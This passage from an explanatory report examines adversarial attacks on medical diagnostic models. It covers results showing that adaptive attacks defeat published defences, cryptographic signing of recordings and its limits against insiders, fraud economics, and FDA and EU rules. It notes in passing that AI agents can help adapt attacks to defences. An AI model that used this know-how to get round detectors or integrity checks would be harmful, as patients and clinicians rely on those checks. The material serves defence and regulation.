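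A detector, by contrast, is meant to flag attacked images without changing them. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) trained detectors for CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI. Their best detector distinguished PGD-attacked images from unaltered ones with 100% accuracy for CT and mammograms and 90% for MRI. Detection was weaker for very small changes, but those also affected the diagnosis less.

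Joel and colleagues also compared detection with adversarial training on sets in which half the images were attacked. For mammograms, the detector raised the diagnostic model's accuracy from 50% to 76%, while adversarial training raised it to 67%. For MRI, adversarial training did better, with 88% accuracy compared with 74% for the detector. The detector's scores exclude the attacked images it caught, although those patients still need a diagnosis.

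None of these attacks tried to fool the detector. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, had already found that this makes a huge difference. They rebuilt five published defences and tested each against the attack its inventors had used, then against an adaptive attack with the same limit on changes. The table gives the accuracy for diagnosis:

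| Defence and images | No attack | Attack, no defence | Original attack, with defence | Adaptive attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unusual network activity, chest X-rays | 95% | 0% | 90% | 4% |
| Detector plus adversarial training, chest X-rays | 80% | 0% | 45% | 19% |
| Detector plus adversarial training, retinal scans | 99% | 0% | 52% | 14% |
| Average of several networks, CT | 85% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
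| Built-in denoiser, chest X-rays | 86% | 30% | 43% | 3% |
| Extra layers meant to resist attacks, chest X-rays | 85% | 62% | 50% | 23% |

The failure of the averaged networks is the most worrying result, because those networks had also trained on attacked images. Adversarial training evidently doesn't help much if the training attacks are too weak or too different from the real attack. The denoiser failed even though the attacker didn't have the target's parameters and had to develop the attack on similar models.

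Levy and colleagues replaced the networks in two of the defences, the average and the extra layers, because the originals performed poorly on their data. The results for those two therefore apply to close copies of the defences. The results for the other three are stronger evidence. In 2023, Joel and colleagues still cited the first detector as effective, a year after Levy and colleagues had cut its accuracy to 4%.

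Developers who rely on an odd-one-out network, a decorrelated ensemble or plausibility checks should expect attackers to adapt to these defenses too. Carlini and colleagues showed that AI agents can now do some of the adapting.

### Signing the recording

A digital signature avoids this contest because the software doesn't have to judge whether a tracing looks suspicious. It only has to check whether anything has changed:

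1. The recorder computes a hash of the signal $x$, a short fingerprint that comes out completely different if even one voltage changes.
2. The recorder signs the hash with a private key that only it holds.
3. It sends the signal and the signature to the hospital's system.
4. Just before the model reads the signal, software computes the hash again and uses the recorder's public key to check it against the signature.

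An attacker can alter the file and compute a new hash but can't produce a matching signature without the private key, even if they know the model's gradient.

Finlayson and colleagues suggested storing a fingerprint, or hash, of the data at capture. This is simpler than a digital signature, but it works only if the attacker can't replace the stored hash as well, so it needs secure storage that many hospitals may not have. Levy and colleagues prefer signatures, and also recommend encrypting the network and updating its software regularly. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already has a place for signatures, and some scanners can create them. A signature made by the scanner would have exposed the tumours that Mirsky and colleagues forged, as long as the receiving software checked it.

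How much a signature on the signal protects a hybrid model depends on where its features come from:

| What the attacker does | Arrangement A | Arrangement B, using the fields as sent | Arrangement B, with features recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters the stored signal | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Edits only the feature fields | Not possible, no separate fields | Missed | No effect |
| Alters the signal and the fields | Not possible, no separate fields | Caught | Caught |
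| Alters the signal before the recorder signs it | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Controls the signing key | Missed | Missed | Missed |

One signature is enough under arrangement A, because the software verifies the signal and then computes the features from it, so both inputs come from the genuine recording. In arrangement B, the QRS duration arrives in a separate field, so a valid signature on the signal does not protect it.

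The recorder could sign the features too, but it would have to sign them together with the signal. Otherwise, an attacker could combine one patient's tracing with another patient's QRS duration, and both signatures would be valid. The recorder's signature also would not cover features that a hospital system computes later or that a doctor corrects.

A better solution is to discard the fields and recompute the features from the signed signal, which turns arrangement B into A. Keeping the fields and comparing them with recomputed values is less secure because two programs rarely measure a wave identically, so the comparison must allow small differences. If the software accepts differences of up to 10 milliseconds, a clinic can still change a QRS duration from 145 to 152 milliseconds, which exceeds the 150-millisecond threshold in the earlier pacemaker example.

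Recomputing the features can worsen a model's performance if the new measurements differ from those it learned from. That may be one reason EchoNext-Mini scored slightly lower when Otabor and colleagues computed the intervals themselves, although differences between the hospitals' patients could also explain it. A developer who plans to recompute the features should train and test the model on recomputed ones.

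Signatures also cause practical problems. Compressing or filtering a recording changes its hash, so the hospital has to keep the signed original and process it only after verification. Someone could also substitute another patient's recording, or an old one from the same patient, and its signature would still be valid, so the recorder has to sign the patient's identity and the time along with the voltages.

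A signature can't help when the signal is false before the recorder signs it. A recorder would have signed Ono and colleagues' false pulses along with the real heartbeats. The FDA warns in its final guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), that cryptographic checks "do not verify data validity" and that they depend on keeping the keys secret and on the integrity of the devices that hold them.

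This is a serious limitation because the most plausible attackers often own the recorder. A dental practice that keeps the signing key on an ordinary office computer can alter an X-ray and then sign it. Locking the key inside the X-ray machine would prevent this, but the practice could still use genuine X-rays selectively. A trial sponsor or device supplier that controls the keys can sign anything. Signatures therefore work best against outsiders, and they work against a clinic only when the clinic can't access the key.

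### Human review and independent measurements

A doctor who reads the tracing can often catch an attack whose changes to the tracing are too subtle to see, because the model's result won't match the doctor's own reading. This check works best if doctors interpret the tracing before they see the model's answer. However, it takes up the time the model was supposed to save, and it doesn't work against a good forgery. In a borderline case, a doctor's disagreement with the model doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the data.

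An insurer can make this fraud unprofitable by rechecking only some approved claims. In the earlier invented example, a subtly altered X-ray earned the dentist $580 on average before any penalty. A $50,000 penalty would wipe out that profit if the chance of getting caught were at least about 1.2%. Rechecking a random 2% of approved claims would be enough if examiners always noticed the healthy tooth. But a dentist who can blame the software may face a much smaller penalty. If the penalty were $5,000, the insurer would have to recheck almost a fifth of approved claims.

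An independent measurement, such as a troponin test, can expose a forged ECG even when it deceives the doctor, but requiring the two results to agree also sends some genuine cases for review. Repeating the ECG on another machine is quicker and would probably reveal a change to one stored file. It wouldn't help against an intruder who alters every recording that crosses the network, or a dishonest clinic that makes both recordings.

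### What the FDA asks for

The binding US rule is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It covers new marketing submissions for "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. Under the FDA's broad interpretation, even a USB port can count as an ability to connect. Most diagnostic models that run on hospital networks probably qualify.

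Section 524B requires the manufacturer to submit a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after the product goes on sale. It must also have processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and it must provide updates and a list of the product's software components. These duties suit ordinary software bugs better than adversarial examples. A programmer can often patch a bug in a few lines of code, but making a model less sensitive to small changes in its input may require retraining it and checking its accuracy again.

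The FDA's final guidance of February 2026 explains how to meet these duties, but its recommendations aren't binding. It advises manufacturers to verify that nobody has modified incoming data, which would support signed recordings. It also advises them to check that values fall within safe limits, but this wouldn't catch a QRS duration changed from 145 to 152 milliseconds, since both are plausible. The chapter on testing recommends misuse cases, malformed inputs and attempts to break into the device. A manufacturer could include adversarial examples among the misuse cases, but the chapter doesn't explicitly recommend them.

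Under the same guidance, manufacturers can submit less security documentation for changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity, such as a change to an algorithm that leaves the software's structure and connections the same. Retraining a diagnostic network on new data seems to count as this kind of algorithm change, but it can make the network easier or harder to fool.

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is the document that deals directly with adversarial examples. It uses the term "model evasion" for attacks in which someone crafts or modifies an input to make a model misclassify it. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider adversarial training and strict input checks, and asks them to explain how they handle any loss of accuracy.

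At a minimum, the draft calls for penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the device, and fuzz testing, which feeds software malformed inputs to see whether it fails. Fuzz testing is a poor way to find adversarial examples, because random changes rarely do as much damage as calculated ones of the same strength. A penetration tester might try a calculated attack on the model, but the draft doesn't specifically require one.

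The draft dates from January 2025, and the FDA marks it "not for implementation". The agency put finishing it on a lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is among the top priorities for fiscal 2027. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The FDA can still raise the issue when it reviews a product. Its 2026 guidance gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks encryption against a newly discovered threat. The agency could ask for more test data and would likely refuse clearance if the data were inadequate. It could presumably do the same for a model that is vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

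### What the EU asks for

The EU's AI Act is more explicit. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which the article describes as inputs designed to make a model fail. Providers can choose their own defences, and the article sets no perturbation budget or pass mark.

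The reference to unauthorised third parties may not cover some medical fraud, since a dentist who submits an altered X-ray may be an authorised user of the system. The separate duty to address adversarial examples doesn't mention who makes them, so it probably covers this case.

Article 15 doesn't apply to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists medical devices in the second group. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the dates are now fixed, whereas the European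 Commission had proposed linking them to readiness.

The rules could change again before 2028. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the EU's medical device laws the main framework for these products, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. That could alter how Article 15 applies to a diagnostic model.

### Testing the signal and its features together

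Article 15 does not require manufacturers to attack a signal and its features together, and the FDA's advice on AI cybersecurity and security testing does not recommend it. A manufacturer could therefore attack only the waveform branch of a hybrid model and report that the model resisted the attack.

A useful test would follow the data's path through the actual product. Under arrangement A, testers would alter the signal and let the product's software recompute every feature. Under arrangement B, they would need to test changes to the signal alone, to the fields alone and to both together. They would also need to know about any consistency check or referral rule and try to get past it. Jia and Liao want regulators to go further and include realistic forgeries in the approval process.

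Finlayson and colleagues warned in 2019 against regulating too early. Rules based on the wrong threat could slow useful products, and keeping vulnerable models out of hospitals until they are secure might harm more patients than it protects. They suggested smaller steps, such as adding protections against tampering to the US quality rules for clinical laboratories. Requiring the tests above would also be a fairly small step, because manufacturers would have to disclose how easily a model can be fooled, but regulators would not have to ban every model that fails.
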